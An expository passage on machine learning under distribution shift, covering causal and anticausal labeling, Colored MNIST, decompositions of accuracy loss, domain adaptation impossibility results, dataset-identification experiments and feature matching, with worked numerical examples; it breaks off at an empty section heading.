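Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) argue in *Generalization in anti-causal learning* that most machine learning tasks are anticausal. Eric, a speaker in the dialogue by Arjovsky and colleagues, holds that most are causal, because the label is an annotator's response to the image. Arjovsky's thesis makes Eric's argument more precise with an example in which several annotators vote on whether an image shows a cow. The probability that this procedure gives image $x$ a positive label is, by definition, $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$, so this expectation stays the same as long as the procedure does.

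Much of the disagreement comes from using one symbol for two different labels. Write $Y^*$ for the digit that the writer intended and $Y$ for the digit that an annotator reads. The causal chain is

$$Y^*\to X\to Y.$$

If ones become more common, $P(Y^*\mid X)$ changes for the ambiguous scrawl, but $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same as long as the annotator sees only the image and always reads such a scrawl the same way. Both sides can therefore be right about digits, and which argument applies to a dataset depends on what its makers recorded. The classification is still disputed. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (2025) lists Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node tissue images from several hospitals, as an anticausal dataset, but on Eric's view it would be causal if pathologists made the labels by looking at those same images.

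A stable annotation procedure guarantees only that the model imitates the same annotators everywhere. If they consistently mistake one species of deer for another, the conditional distribution of labels given inputs is stable even though those labels are wrong.

Eric adds that datasets often use several annotators per image to make the label nearly deterministic. This works for random errors. If three annotators are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 97% of the time. But voting doesn't remove systematic differences between environments, and it can enlarge them. In the earlier example, annotators label a sentence offensive 90% of the time in some environments and 10% of the time in others. With a majority vote of three, these probabilities become 97% and 3%.

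The relation between input and label can change even when annotators look carefully at every input. Annotators may know something that the model doesn't. For example, a moderator may read the whole conversation while the classifier gets only one comment. The label then depends on the conversation, so the same comment can receive different labels on different websites. Similarly, an annotator who knows that ones are common on a certain form may read the ambiguous scrawl as a 1, so the label again depends on $P(Y)$. The labeling guidelines can also change. If a company broadens its definition of harassment, the same comment can be acceptable one year and a violation the next.

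### Labels that do not come from the input

Irma points out that some labels are not derived from the input, such as when an X-ray is labeled with the result of a tumor biopsy on the same patient. Suppose a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of patients with a tumor and 10% of patients without one. In a screening program where 1% of patients have a tumor, a patient with the shadow has a 7% chance of having one. In a cancer clinic where 30% do, the chance is 77%. If a hospital trains a model on equal numbers of patients from both places, the best pooled prediction for a patient with the shadow is 59%, which is far too high for the screening program and too low for the clinic.

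Biopsy labels also exist only for patients whom doctors chose to biopsy. Schölkopf and colleagues, crediting earlier work by Amos Storkey, note that selecting examples by a variable that both the cause and the effect influence can change both the distribution of causes and the apparent mechanism. The decision to biopsy is such a variable if it depends on both the X-ray and other signs of a tumor. Two hospitals with different referral habits could therefore record different relations between shadows and tumors even if their patients were alike.

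The annotation argument also does not cover models that predict one part of an input from another. In language-model pretraining, the best-known case, $X$ is the beginning of a text and $Y$ is the next word. Both come from the same writer, so there is no separate labeling procedure to hold the relation fixed. After "she walked along the bank and", the next word is likely to differ between a fishing magazine and a financial newspaper. Arjovsky observes that in such problems the conditional expectation can easily change whenever the distribution of inputs does. A longer context can restore some stability, because earlier paragraphs often show what kind of publication the text is from.

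The direction of causation is only a rough guide to stability. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that estimate a person's age from molecular data. The task is anticausal because the label, age, affects the input, the molecules. Yet the best-known of these models, which Steve Horvath built from chemical marks on DNA, has predicted age very well in many groups outside its training data, although it sometimes does worse on ethnicities that were not in that data. Paul and colleagues warn against taking this stability as evidence that the marks cause aging.

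A household's income and size help determine whether it receives food stamps, so predicting receipt from household data is largely predicting an effect from its causes. But Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Shift Happens* that eligibility rules differ between US states, so identical households in different states can have different chances of receiving food stamps.

### What ERM does when the conditional changes

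In the linear example from Arjovsky's thesis, $X_1$ is a cause of the label $Y$, $X_2=\beta Y+\text{noise}$ is an effect of it, and only $\beta$ changes between environments. All the random terms are normal with variance 1.

Suppose all the training data come from one environment. Given $X_1$ alone, the best guess for $Y$ is $X_1$, with an error variance of 1. Dividing $X_2$ by $\beta$ gives a second estimate of $Y$, with an error variance of $1/\beta^2$. The two errors are independent and normally distributed, so the best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, which yields the formula given earlier:

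$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_1,X_2]=\frac{1\cdot X_1+\beta^2\cdot(X_2/\beta)}{1+\beta^2}=\frac{1}{1+\beta^2}X_1+\frac{\beta}{1+\beta^2}X_2.$$

The mean squared error of this prediction is $1/(1+\beta^2)$. With $\beta=10$, the weights are about 0.01 on $X_1$ and 0.10 on $X_2$. The error is about 0.01, compared with 1 for a model that uses only $X_1$.

Now use the trained model in an environment with a different value, $\beta'$. Substituting $X_2=\beta'Y+\text{noise}$ into the prediction gives the error

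$$\frac{(\beta^2-\beta\beta')^2+(1+\beta^2-\beta\beta')^2+\beta^2}{(1+\beta^2)^2}.$$

| $\beta'$ at test time | Error of the model trained at $\beta=10$ | Error using $X_1$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.99 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 1 |
| −10 | 7.9 | 1 |
| −200 | 865 | 1 |

At $\beta'=-200$, $X_2$ is roughly $-200Y$, so the model predicts about $-20Y$. Under smaller shifts, where $\beta'$ lies between about 3 and 17, the model still predicts better than one that uses only $X_1$. Whether using $X_2$ was a mistake therefore depends on how far $\beta$ moves, which we cannot learn from data from a single environment.

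More data does not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data. A larger sample only brings the fitted weights closer to 0.01 and 0.10. The failure comes entirely from the change in $P(Y\mid X)$, because the other conditions hold. Both inputs can take any real value in every environment, and a linear model can represent the conditional mean exactly.

Arjovsky and colleagues use a variant in which the equation for $X_2$ is always $X_2=Y+\text{noise}$, with noise variance 1, and the environments differ in the variance $\sigma^2$ of the noise in $Y$. The best weights are $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$ on $X_2$. At $\sigma^2=10$ the best model puts a weight of 0.91 on $X_2$, the effect of $Y$, and at $\sigma^2=0.1$ it puts the same weight on $X_1$, the cause. Schölkopf and colleagues describe this pattern, in which $P(Y\mid X)$ changes with the distribution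 of the label even though the mechanism from label to input is fixed.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built an image dataset with much the same structure as the linear example. They gave each MNIST image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and flipped it with probability 0.25 to get the final label. They then colored the image red if the final label was 1 and green if it was 0, but swapped the color with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. The digit's shape corresponds to $X_1$ and the color to $X_2$.

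Bayes' rule gives the probability of each label for a given image. The table shows it for a 7, whose preliminary label is 1.

| Environment | Accuracy of shape rule | Accuracy of color rule | Chance that a red 7 has label 1 | Chance that a green 7 has label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 75% | 80% | 92% | 43% |
| Second training environment | 75% | 90% | 96% | 25% |
| Test environment | 75% | 10% | 25% | 96% |

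A green 7 has identical pixels in all three environments, but its most likely label is 0 in the training environments and 1 in the test environment, so no single model can be the best in all three. If the training environments contribute equally, a green 7 in the pooled data has label 1 with probability 35%. The best classifier for the pooled data therefore predicts the label indicated by the color whenever color and shape disagree. It is right 85% of the time on new images from the training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment.

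The experiment's results were close to this. Over ten runs, networks trained with ERM averaged 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, where random guessing would give 50%. Since no classifier can average more than 85% on new images from the training environments, the networks had probably also memorized some of the flipped labels. Networks trained with ERM on grayscale copies of the images scored 73.5% in the training environments and 73.0% in the test environment, close to 75%, the most that shape alone allows.

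The color is worth using only because of the label noise. Without the noise, the shape would determine the label exactly, and a green 7 would have label 1 everywhere. The problem would then resemble the one with cows and camels, where ERM relies on the core feature if it has enough data and capacity. With the noise, the shape no longer contains all the information about the label. The color depends on the label after flipping, so green on a 7 is evidence that its label was flipped. In the pooled data, the color disagrees with the label 15% of the time and the shape disagrees 25% of the time, so the best classifier follows the color when the two conflict. With only 10% label noise, it would follow the shape.

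Colored MNIST is weak evidence about ordinary photographs. ERM fails on it because $P(Y\mid X)$ changes, and that change was deliberately built into the dataset. If annotators label photographs consistently, $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same, so a classifier's failure on cows at the beach needs a different explanation.

### How much of a real drop comes from changed labels

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a way to split a drop in accuracy into a part due to $P(X)$ and a part due to $P(Y\mid X)$. The difficulty is that one can compare labels only for inputs that occur in both the training and the target data. They therefore construct a shared distribution $S$ that puts most of its weight on inputs common in both, with density proportional to

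$$\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)\,p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)+p_{\text{test}}(x)}.$$

Let $r_{\text{train}}(x)$ and $r_{\text{test}}(x)$ be the model's expected loss at input $x$ under the training labels and the target labels. The increase in risk is then the sum of three differences:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\big(\mathbb{E}_S[r_{\text{train}}]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[r_{\text{train}}]\big)&&\text{change in inputs, training to shared}\\
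+\;&\big(\mathbb{E}_S[r_{\text{test}}]-\mathbb{E}_S[r_{\text{train}}]\big)&&\text{change in labels}\\
+\;&\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[r_{\text{test}}]-\mathbb{E}_S[r_{\text{test}}]\big)&&\text{change in inputs, shared to target.}
\end{aligned}$$

For example, suppose easy cases make up 80% of the training data and 20% of the target data, and the rest are hard. The shared distribution is then half easy and half hard. The model's error rates on easy and hard cases are 5% and 20% under the training labels, and 15% and 30% under the target labels. The overall error rises from 8% to 27%. Of these 19 points, 4.5 come from moving from the training mix to the shared mix, 10 from the changed labels, and 4.5 from moving from the shared mix to the target mix. For real data, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell training inputs from target inputs, and use its probabilities to reweight the examples.

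They applied the method to satellite images and to census records. The figures are percentage points of lost accuracy.

| Training and target data | Inputs, training to shared | Labels given inputs | Inputs, shared to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images from before 2013, then from 2016 on | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Employment in West Virginia, then Maryland, education omitted | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
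| Employment of people up to age 25, then of all ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Employment with people up to 25 overrepresented, then of all ages | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |

The satellite result, from a task of recognizing how people use a piece of land, agrees with Eric's view of image classification. Almost all of the loss comes from the change in inputs. The standard error of the label term is 0.40 points, so changed labels on the shared inputs probably don't have a large effect. But the analysis measured the inputs through the network's learned features, not the pixels. The method also can't compare labels for inputs that occur only in the target data. If the labeling rule differs there, the resulting loss counts as a change in inputs.

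The relation between image and label can be much less stable when the same images are represented by different features. Cai and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Domain Adversarial Neural Network, which is trained to make the features of training images hard to tell apart from those of target images. The two input terms shrank to 0.25 and 1.49 points, but the label term rose to 5.29, and the total drop was almost the same as with ERM. Since the images and labels had not changed, the new features had apparently lost information needed to keep the relation to the label stable. Similarly, the background of a picture alone has an unstable relation to "cow", although the whole picture does not.

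In the West Virginia experiment, the researchers left out education on purpose in order to create a shift in $P(Y\mid X)$. If $U$ is a variable missing from the input, the average label in environment $e$ is

$$\mathbb{E}^e[Y\mid X=x]=\sum_u \mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x,U=u]\,P^e(U=u\mid X=x).$$

Suppose that among people with identical records, 80% of graduates and 60% of non-graduates have jobs. If 20% of these people are graduates in one state and 50% in another, their employment rates are 64% and 70%, although education has the same effect in both states. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland. When the researchers added education and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The experiment shows that a missing variable can cause most of a drop in accuracy and that adding the variable can restore accuracy. It doesn't show how often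 this happens, because the researchers chose which variable to omit. The two experiments on age are also constructed, and mainly check that the method attributes a known shift correctly.

Other researchers do consider changes in $P(Y\mid X)$ typical of tabular data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the contrast with computer vision to consistent human labels in vision and to missing variables and hidden confounders (variables that influence both the input and the label) in tabular data. This is plausible, but a single natural shift in satellite images is weak evidence for the claim about vision.

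For text, it is harder to tell whether the relation between input and label is stable. Human labels for text can be consistent, as they are for photographs, but people disagree more about whether a comment is toxic than about whether a photograph shows a cow. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests for changes in both inputs and outcomes, and detects drops in accuracy on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that people labeled as toxic or not. Detecting a drop does not by itself show how much of it came from changed judgments.

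Reddy and colleagues argue that hidden confounders are pervasive in tabular data. In 11 of the 16 benchmark datasets they considered, the inputs cause the label, which should make $P(Y\mid X)$ stable according to the simple causal argument. But if a state's economic policies affect both household income and the chance of receiving food stamps, the relation between income and food stamps can differ from state to state. They also simulate data in which $Y$ increases with $X$ within every environment, but a linear regression on the pooled data has a negative slope.

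In the linear example, using only the input that causes the label, $X_1$, avoids disaster. The same approach lowered average accuracy when Reddy and colleagues tested it on eight tabular datasets with XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. With only the clearly causal inputs, average accuracy was 81.2% on test data from the training environments and 69.9% in new environments. With all available inputs, it was 85.2% and 77.0%. Most of the gain came from adding inputs that were arguably causal. For a neural network, adding the remaining inputs as well slightly lowered accuracy in new environments, from 73.8% to 73.3%.

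Their explanation is that extra inputs stand in for the missing variables, which makes the relation to the label more stable. The shifts in these datasets may also be fairly mild. In the linear example, an unreliable input still improves predictions when $\beta$ moves from 10 to 5, and it badly harms them only when the relation changes far more.

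## What happens when test inputs lie outside the training inputs?

A stable labeling rule helps ERM only at inputs that occur in training. Arjovsky writes that a model has "a priori no reason to generalize" anywhere else.

### Two rules with the same training error

If we remove the two rare combinations from the cow and camel training pictures, half show cows on grass and half show camels on sand. The shape rule and the background rule both label every training picture correctly. After the flip, 90% of the test pictures show a cow on sand or a camel on grass. The shape rule still makes no errors, but the background rule is wrong 90% of the time. More training pictures would not help us choose between the rules, because they would all show the same two combinations.

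The table shows how the problem develops as the rare combinations become rarer in training. Each rare combination always makes up 45% of the test pictures.

| Training share of each rare combination | Density ratio | Expected number of rare pictures among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 90 | 100 |
| 0.05% | 900 | 10 |
| 0% | infinite | 0 |

In every row but the last, the shape rule has a lower training risk than the background rule, and enough data will reveal the difference. In the last row, the two risks are equal. The density ratio is infinite, so the earlier bound no longer limits the test error.

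Importance weighting, a common correction for covariate shift, multiplies the loss on each training example by its density ratio. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that this method cannot be applied when the training inputs do not cover the test inputs, and describes such gaps as typical of many high-dimensional problems. For example, if the training set has no cows on sand, there are no such examples to weight more heavily.

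Other learning algorithms face the same difficulty. Suppose two worlds produce identical labeled training pictures, but people label pictures by the animal in one world and by the landscape in the other, where "cow" means a grassy scene. The conditional distribution of labels given pictures is stable in both worlds. A deterministic algorithm returns the same classifier in both, and whatever label that classifier gives to a cow on sand is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its error rates on the rare combinations therefore add up to 100% across the two worlds. The landscape world seems absurd only because we already know what "cow" means, and the training labels don't contain that knowledge.

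### Unlabeled test inputs are not enough

An algorithm might do better if it could also look at pictures from the test environment, without their labels. This setting is called domain adaptation. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that might make it work:

- The labeling rule is the same in training and testing (covariate shift).
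- Some model in the class has a low error on both distributions.
- The two input distributions are similar, in the sense that any two models in the class disagree about equally often on both.

They proved that covariate shift plus either one of the other assumptions is not enough for any algorithm that has no labels from the test distribution.

The cows and camels example satisfies the first two assumptions, since the labeling rule is stable and the shape rule is always right. However, the shape and background rules agree on every training picture and disagree on 90% of the test pictures, so the input distributions are far apart. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), an algorithm in such cases can have a probability above one half of returning a classifier whose error rate is also above one half. Unlabeled test pictures would show that cows on sand are common, but not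 how to label them. A single labeled picture of a cow on sand would be enough to choose between the two rules.

Ben-David and colleagues give another example, in which the inputs are similar but no single model fits both distributions. 1,000 training points and 1,000 test points alternate along a line, starting with a test point. Every training point has label 0 and every test point has label 1. The models are thresholds, which predict 1 to the left of some cut and 0 to the right. Two thresholds disagree only on an interval, and the shares of training and test points in any interval differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the input distributions are almost indistinguishable using this class. No input occurs in both, so the covariate shift assumption holds automatically. ERM places the cut to the left of the first training point, so it mislabels at least 999 of the 1,000 test points.

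Learning fails here partly because thresholds can't represent alternating labels. A richer class could represent them, but nothing in the training data would favor that pattern. Ben-David and colleagues add that the example still holds if every missing point gets a very small weight, which makes the supports identical. This is consistent with the earlier finding that equal supports are too weak a condition when data are finite.

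They also show that reweighting the training examples to resemble the test inputs can greatly improve the result on one task and greatly worsen it on another, even when the two tasks look identical from the available data.

Stronger assumptions make adaptation possible, but it can still require a very large number of examples. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, assume that the training and test distributions are closely related and that a small class of predictors contains a correct one for the test task. Even then, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of these examples can be unlabeled test inputs, which are often much cheaper to collect than labeled examples. The number of labeled examples needed then depends only on the VC dimension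 of the class, as in ordinary learning.

All of these are worst-case results, and real problems may be easier. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) instead assumes that the training distribution, the test distribution and the labeling rule are drawn together from a known distribution, and it measures the average test risk. Suppose shape is the right rule in nine out of ten tasks like the cow and camel problem. An algorithm that always chooses shape then has an average error of 9% after the flip, because it is wrong on 90% of the pictures in one task out of ten. But the proportion of tasks where shape is right has to come from something other than the training data.

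### Naming the dataset

To study how often real training and test inputs fail to overlap, we can train a classifier to tell the two collections apart. This is more informative than looking for identical images, since two large collections of photographs rarely share an image even when they come from the same source.

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a linear classifier to identify which of 12 object-recognition datasets an image came from, using 1,000 images from each. They called this task "Name That Dataset". The best classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added data. The datasets differed even in how they showed a single kind of object. Among pictures of cars, for example, Caltech-101 mostly had side views and ImageNet had many racing cars. On cropped pictures of cars from five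 datasets, the classifier was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

They then trained models on each of six datasets to find images containing cars. Average precision, which is high when images with cars rank above images without them, was 53.4% on new images from the same dataset and 27.5% on images from the other five.

Arjovsky connects the two results by arguing that if a classifier can always identify which dataset an image came from, no image can occur in both datasets. The supports are then disjoint, and a model trained on one dataset has no performance guarantee on the other. This inference holds for perfect accuracy, but the reported accuracy is only 39%. Arjovsky also points out that lower accuracy is compatible with completely shared supports.

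For two datasets that are equally common in the test, the best achievable accuracy is

$$\frac{1+\mathrm{TV}}{2},\qquad \mathrm{TV}=\frac12\int |p_1(x)-p_2(x)|\,dx,$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the two input distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if their supports are disjoint. Consider the original cow and camel pictures, in which the rare combinations make up 10% of the training set and 90% of the test set. The best strategy is to answer "test" for a rare combination and "training" for any other picture, which is right 90% of the time. Yet the supports are the same, and ERM can learn the shape rule. If we remove the rare combinations from training, the accuracy of this strategy rises only to 95%, although 90% of the test pictures now lie outside the training support. A high score in the game therefore tells us little about whether ERM will work.

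Modern networks are much better at identifying which dataset an image came from. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) tested this on large, varied collections of internet images, with a million training images from each. A network distinguished YFCC, CC and DataComp with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Across all 20 combinations of three datasets from a pool of six, accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%, and with all six at once it was 69.2%. As a control, Liu and He drew several "datasets" at random from a single collection. Networks could tell these apart only by memorizing individual images, which became infeasible as the number of images grew.

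The networks partly detect traces of image resizing, which are unrelated to what the pictures show. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found that the collections contain images of different original sizes, and that resizing them to a common format leaves these traces. They gave three trained networks 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and the networks each assigned 746 to 831 of them to DataComp. When the researchers shrank every image to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to the usual 224 by 224, which blurs the traces, accuracy on the three datasets fell from 84–87% to 68–72%.

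Saleknia and Sabokrou also grouped the images by content, using features from a pretrained DINOv2 model and no dataset labels. The groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time, and they conclude that the datasets differ little in content, which is probably too strong. A clustering method separates images by whatever varies most, such as animals versus buildings, and can miss a smaller difference between datasets. A linear classifier trained on the same DINOv2 features identified the correct dataset 67% of the time, though it may have used traces of resizing as well as content.

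The effect on ERM depends heavily on how the test inputs differ from the training inputs. Two photographs of the same cow with different resizing traces are different inputs, so two collections could have disjoint supports because of the traces alone. In that case, a model could ignore the traces without losing accuracy.

In another experiment, which bears more directly on missing inputs, Torralba and Efros trained detectors for cars and people on one dataset at a time. They tested them on objects from the same dataset, but drew the test images without the object from all six datasets. For three popular datasets, performance fell by about 20%, although the number of images without the object was the same. The detectors apparently misclassified unfamiliar things as cars or people. We can't tell from this experiment whether those things were absent from training or merely rare. The larger drop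 between datasets is even harder to interpret, because annotators may also have defined the same category differently.

### Which features need to be covered

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, work out which features need shared supports in linear classification. In their model, the core features $Z_{\text{core}}$ determine the label up to some noise:

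$$Y=\mathbf{1}\left[w^*\cdot Z_{\text{core}}\ge 0\right]\oplus N,\qquad X=S\,(Z_{\text{core}},Z_{\text{spu}}).$$

The noise $N$ flips the label with a fixed probability $q$ below one half, independently of all the features. The model receives only $X$, which consists of the core and spurious features mixed by an invertible matrix $S$. The weights $w^*$, the noise level and $S$ are the same in every environment, but the distribution of the features can change. The goal is to achieve the lowest possible error rate, $q$, in every environment.

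The theorem makes three assumptions about the features. Both kinds have a limited range in training. The training examples leave a gap on each side of the true boundary, so that no core features lie arbitrarily close to it. Finally, every value of the core features that can occur at test time also occurs in some training environment. Under these assumptions:

- If every combination of core and spurious features that can occur at test time also occurs in training, ERM succeeds.
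- If the spurious features can take values at test time that never occur in training, ERM fails.

ERM succeeds when the training and test inputs have the same support because any classifier with the minimum training error $q$ agrees with the true rule on essentially all the inputs that can occur. It can fail on inputs outside the training support because the training inputs leave a gap around the boundary, so the boundary can tilt without crossing any of them. A tilted classifier may give some weight to a spurious feature. If that feature has a limited range in training, the weight may not change any training predictions, but a large enough new value of the feature can change the prediction at test time.

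For a small example based on theirs, let the shape score $s$ be 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and let the background score $b$ be 1 for grass and 0 for sand. All four combinations occur in training. Consider the classifier that predicts "cow" when

$$(s-0.5)+0.5\,(b-0.5)\ge 0.$$

Suppose a classifier adds a term for an animal's shape and a term for the background, and predicts a cow if the sum is positive and a camel if it is negative. Shape has twice the weight of background, so the classifier labels both animals correctly on grass and on sand, the two backgrounds in the training data. For a cow on sand, the sum is $0.5-0.25=0.25$. Snow is a new background whose term is $-1.25$, so the sum for a cow on snow is $0.5-1.25=-0.75$, and the classifier predicts a camel. A classifier with no weight on the background would still be right. Both classifiers have zero training error, so minimizing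 it gives no reason to choose the one that ignores the background.

As long as no new backgrounds appear, using a spurious feature does not increase this classifier's error. Ahuja and colleagues make the same point about their theorem, noting that when the joint supports overlap, some ERM solutions rely on spurious features and still reach the lowest possible error in every environment.

Neither part of the theorem covers the cow and camel problem with two empty combinations. Both animals and both backgrounds occur in training, but two of their combinations do not. The two rules at the start of this section show that ERM can fail here as well, so checking the range of each feature separately is not enough.

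If the core features can take new values at test time, Ahuja and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success. Suppose there are two core features, $z_1$ and $z_2$. In training, $z_1$ lies between 1 and 2 for cows and between $-2$ and $-1$ for camels, while $z_2$ always lies between $-1$ and 1. The rules "cow if $z_1\ge 0$" and "cow if $z_1+0.5z_2\ge 0$" both fit every training example, so either could be the true rule. But at $z_1=1$ and $z_2=-4$, the first rule gives cow and the second gives camel.

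In linear regression, ERM needs no overlap when the core features contain all the information the input has about the label and the training inputs vary enough to determine every weight. Numerical labels determine the slope of a line, and the slope determines its values everywhere. Class labels give less information because they show only which side of the boundary an example is on, and many boundaries can separate the same examples.

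### Assumptions that permit extrapolation

Linearity is the simplest assumption that allows a model to extend beyond its training inputs. Arjovsky points out that linear functions estimated on disjoint parts of the input space can be compared everywhere, because each estimate fixes the function's values on the whole space. But a good fit in training is weak evidence that the true relation is linear. Suppose it is $y=x^2$ and the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best line is $y=x-\tfrac16$, with a typical error of about 0.07. At $x=10$, this line predicts about 9.8 instead of the correct value of 100.

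Smoothness is a weaker assumption, and it supports predictions only near the training inputs. If neither the true average label nor the model's prediction changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance, the error at a test input is at most the error at the nearest training input plus $2L$ times the distance between them. The alternating points on the line violate this assumption because neighbors have opposite labels however close they are.

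Arjovsky discusses a robotic hand that learned to move a cube entirely in simulation. Its developers widened the range of training inputs by randomly varying the simulator's settings instead of trying to build one perfect simulation. Real camera images probably still lay outside that range. Arjovsky therefore argues that a system like this needs either stability under small changes or some compositional structure in its representation.

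A compositional model combines parts according to rules that stay the same in new combinations. In Arjovsky's example, once somebody tells us that the made-up word "blep" names a fruit that looks like an orange and tastes like an apple, we can understand a sentence about blep pie, although we have never seen those words together.

The simplest mathematical version is an additive function, $f(\text{animal},\text{background})=g(\text{animal})+h(\text{background})$. For any such function,

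$$f(\text{cow},\text{sand})+f(\text{camel},\text{grass})=f(\text{cow},\text{grass})+f(\text{camel},\text{sand}).$$

If we label cows 1 and camels 0, the right side of the equation is $1+0$ for the training pictures, so the two missing values must add up to 1. This rules out calling both missing combinations cows, but it still allows both of our rules, since shape gives $1+0$ and background gives $0+1$. If training also included cows on sand, the equation would determine the label of a camel on grass without any examples of one.

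*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this kind of structure helps on real tabular data. Their model adds up smooth curves for single inputs and products of such curves for pairs of inputs. They compared it with LightGBM, a popular method based on decision trees. To create test data outside the training data, they cut a connected region out of the middle of each dataset, searching for regions where a simpler model made large errors. They measured performance with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the mean.

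The additive model's $R^2$ fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of 22 datasets. On concrete-strength data, for example, it fell by 0.19, compared with 0.46 for LightGBM. On average, it fell by 0.25 less than LightGBM's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.49. Two datasets account for more than half of that average, and the median difference is only about 0.12. On one dataset, the additive model's $R^2$ fell much more than LightGBM's, by 0.87 compared with 0.20.

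The experiment shows that a model's form can affect its performance in a gap, but not that either model extrapolates reliably. The researchers prepared 40 datasets and excluded 13 because neither model did better in the missing region than predicting the mean. The regions were surrounded by training data, so predicting inside them is probably easier than predicting beyond the edge of the data. For most datasets, the researchers used a nearest-neighbor model to find difficult regions. This may have favored the additive model, since decision trees also predict by averaging nearby labels.

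Ahuja and colleagues propose preferring compressed representations, which keep as little information about the input as possible. Suppose background matches shape in 90% of training pictures and both animals are equally common. Shape and background together contain about 1.47 bits of information, while each alone contains 1 bit. Background alone leads to errors, so a learner that minimizes information while keeping zero error would choose shape. Under further assumptions, the training data then doesn't need to cover the values that spurious features take at test time. But if background always matches shape in training, both features predict perfectly with 1 bit each, and the preference doesn't favor either.

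### When matched features lose the label

Another approach is to convert inputs into features that look alike in training and testing. For example, a suitable network might give a photograph and a sketch of a dog similar features, which could explain the earlier PACS results. Many domain adaptation methods try to create such features deliberately. They train a feature map $\Phi$ so that $\Phi(X)$ has the same distribution in both environments, which means the features don't reveal which environment an input came from. They also train a classifier on top of $\Phi$ to fit the training labels.

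Arjovsky gives an example with handwritten digits in which making the features have the same distribution in training and test hurts accuracy. All ten digits are equally common in training, but 90% of the test images are nines. A classifier that is accurate in training predicts "nine" for 10% of the training images. If the features have the same distribution at test time, it also predicts "nine" for 10% of the test images, so it correctly labels at most 10 of every 90 nines. Even if it labels all the other digits correctly, its accuracy is at most $10\%+10\%=20\%$. Ordinary ERM would have had no trouble, because the test images are the same kinds of digits in different proportions.

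Feature matching can fail even with equal label proportions. In the cow and camel problem with two empty combinations, half of the pictures have grass and half have sand, both in training and after the flip. If $\Phi$ extracts only the background, its distribution is the same in training and test, and the classifier has zero training error. But it is wrong on 90% of the test pictures, because the relation between feature and label has reversed. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* constructs a similar counterexample, in which the features match and the training error is low, but adaptation still fails.

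Matching only the supports, rather than the full distributions, would avoid the problem with the nines. Arjovsky suggests doing this with a mild version of feature matching that has a small weight in the training objective. Matching the supports would not help with the cows and camels, since grass and sand both occur in training and testing.

Researchers often justify feature matching with a bound on the test error:

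$$\text{test error}\le\text{training error}+\text{distance between feature distributions}+\lambda^*.$$

Here $\lambda^*$ is the lowest sum of training and test error that any single classifier can achieve using the features. Arjovsky objects that many people treat $\lambda^*$ as a constant, although it depends on $\Phi$. For the background feature, the training error and the distance are both zero, but $\lambda^*$ is 0.9, because the best single classifier is the background rule, which has 0% training error and 90% test error. For the shape feature, all three terms are zero. Only $\lambda^*$ distinguishes the useless background feature from the perfect shape feature, and nobody can calculate it without labels from the test environment.

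## Why can too little data make ERM rely on spurious features?

A training set can miss rare inputs even when the training distribution includes them. Suppose cows on sand make up 0.1% of all pictures. A sample of 1,000 pictures then has a 37% chance of containing no cow on sand, since $0.999^{1000}\approx0.37$. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 3,000 pictures. If a problem has 100 combinations of animal and background that are each this rare, a sample of 1,000 pictures misses about 37 of them on average.

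A combination that is missing by chance affects ERM in the same way as one that can never occur, so the shape rule and the background rule again have the same training error. More data from the same source would eventually give the two rules different training errors, unlike in the earlier case with two empty combinations.

A few rare examples may not be enough to distinguish the two rules, however. If the model class contained only those rules, a single cow on sand would eliminate the background rule. But an overparameterized network can use the background for almost every picture and fit the one exception through details that occur in no other picture. This network and one that uses shape both have zero training error, so which one is learned depends on the training procedure.

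### Why training favors cheap features

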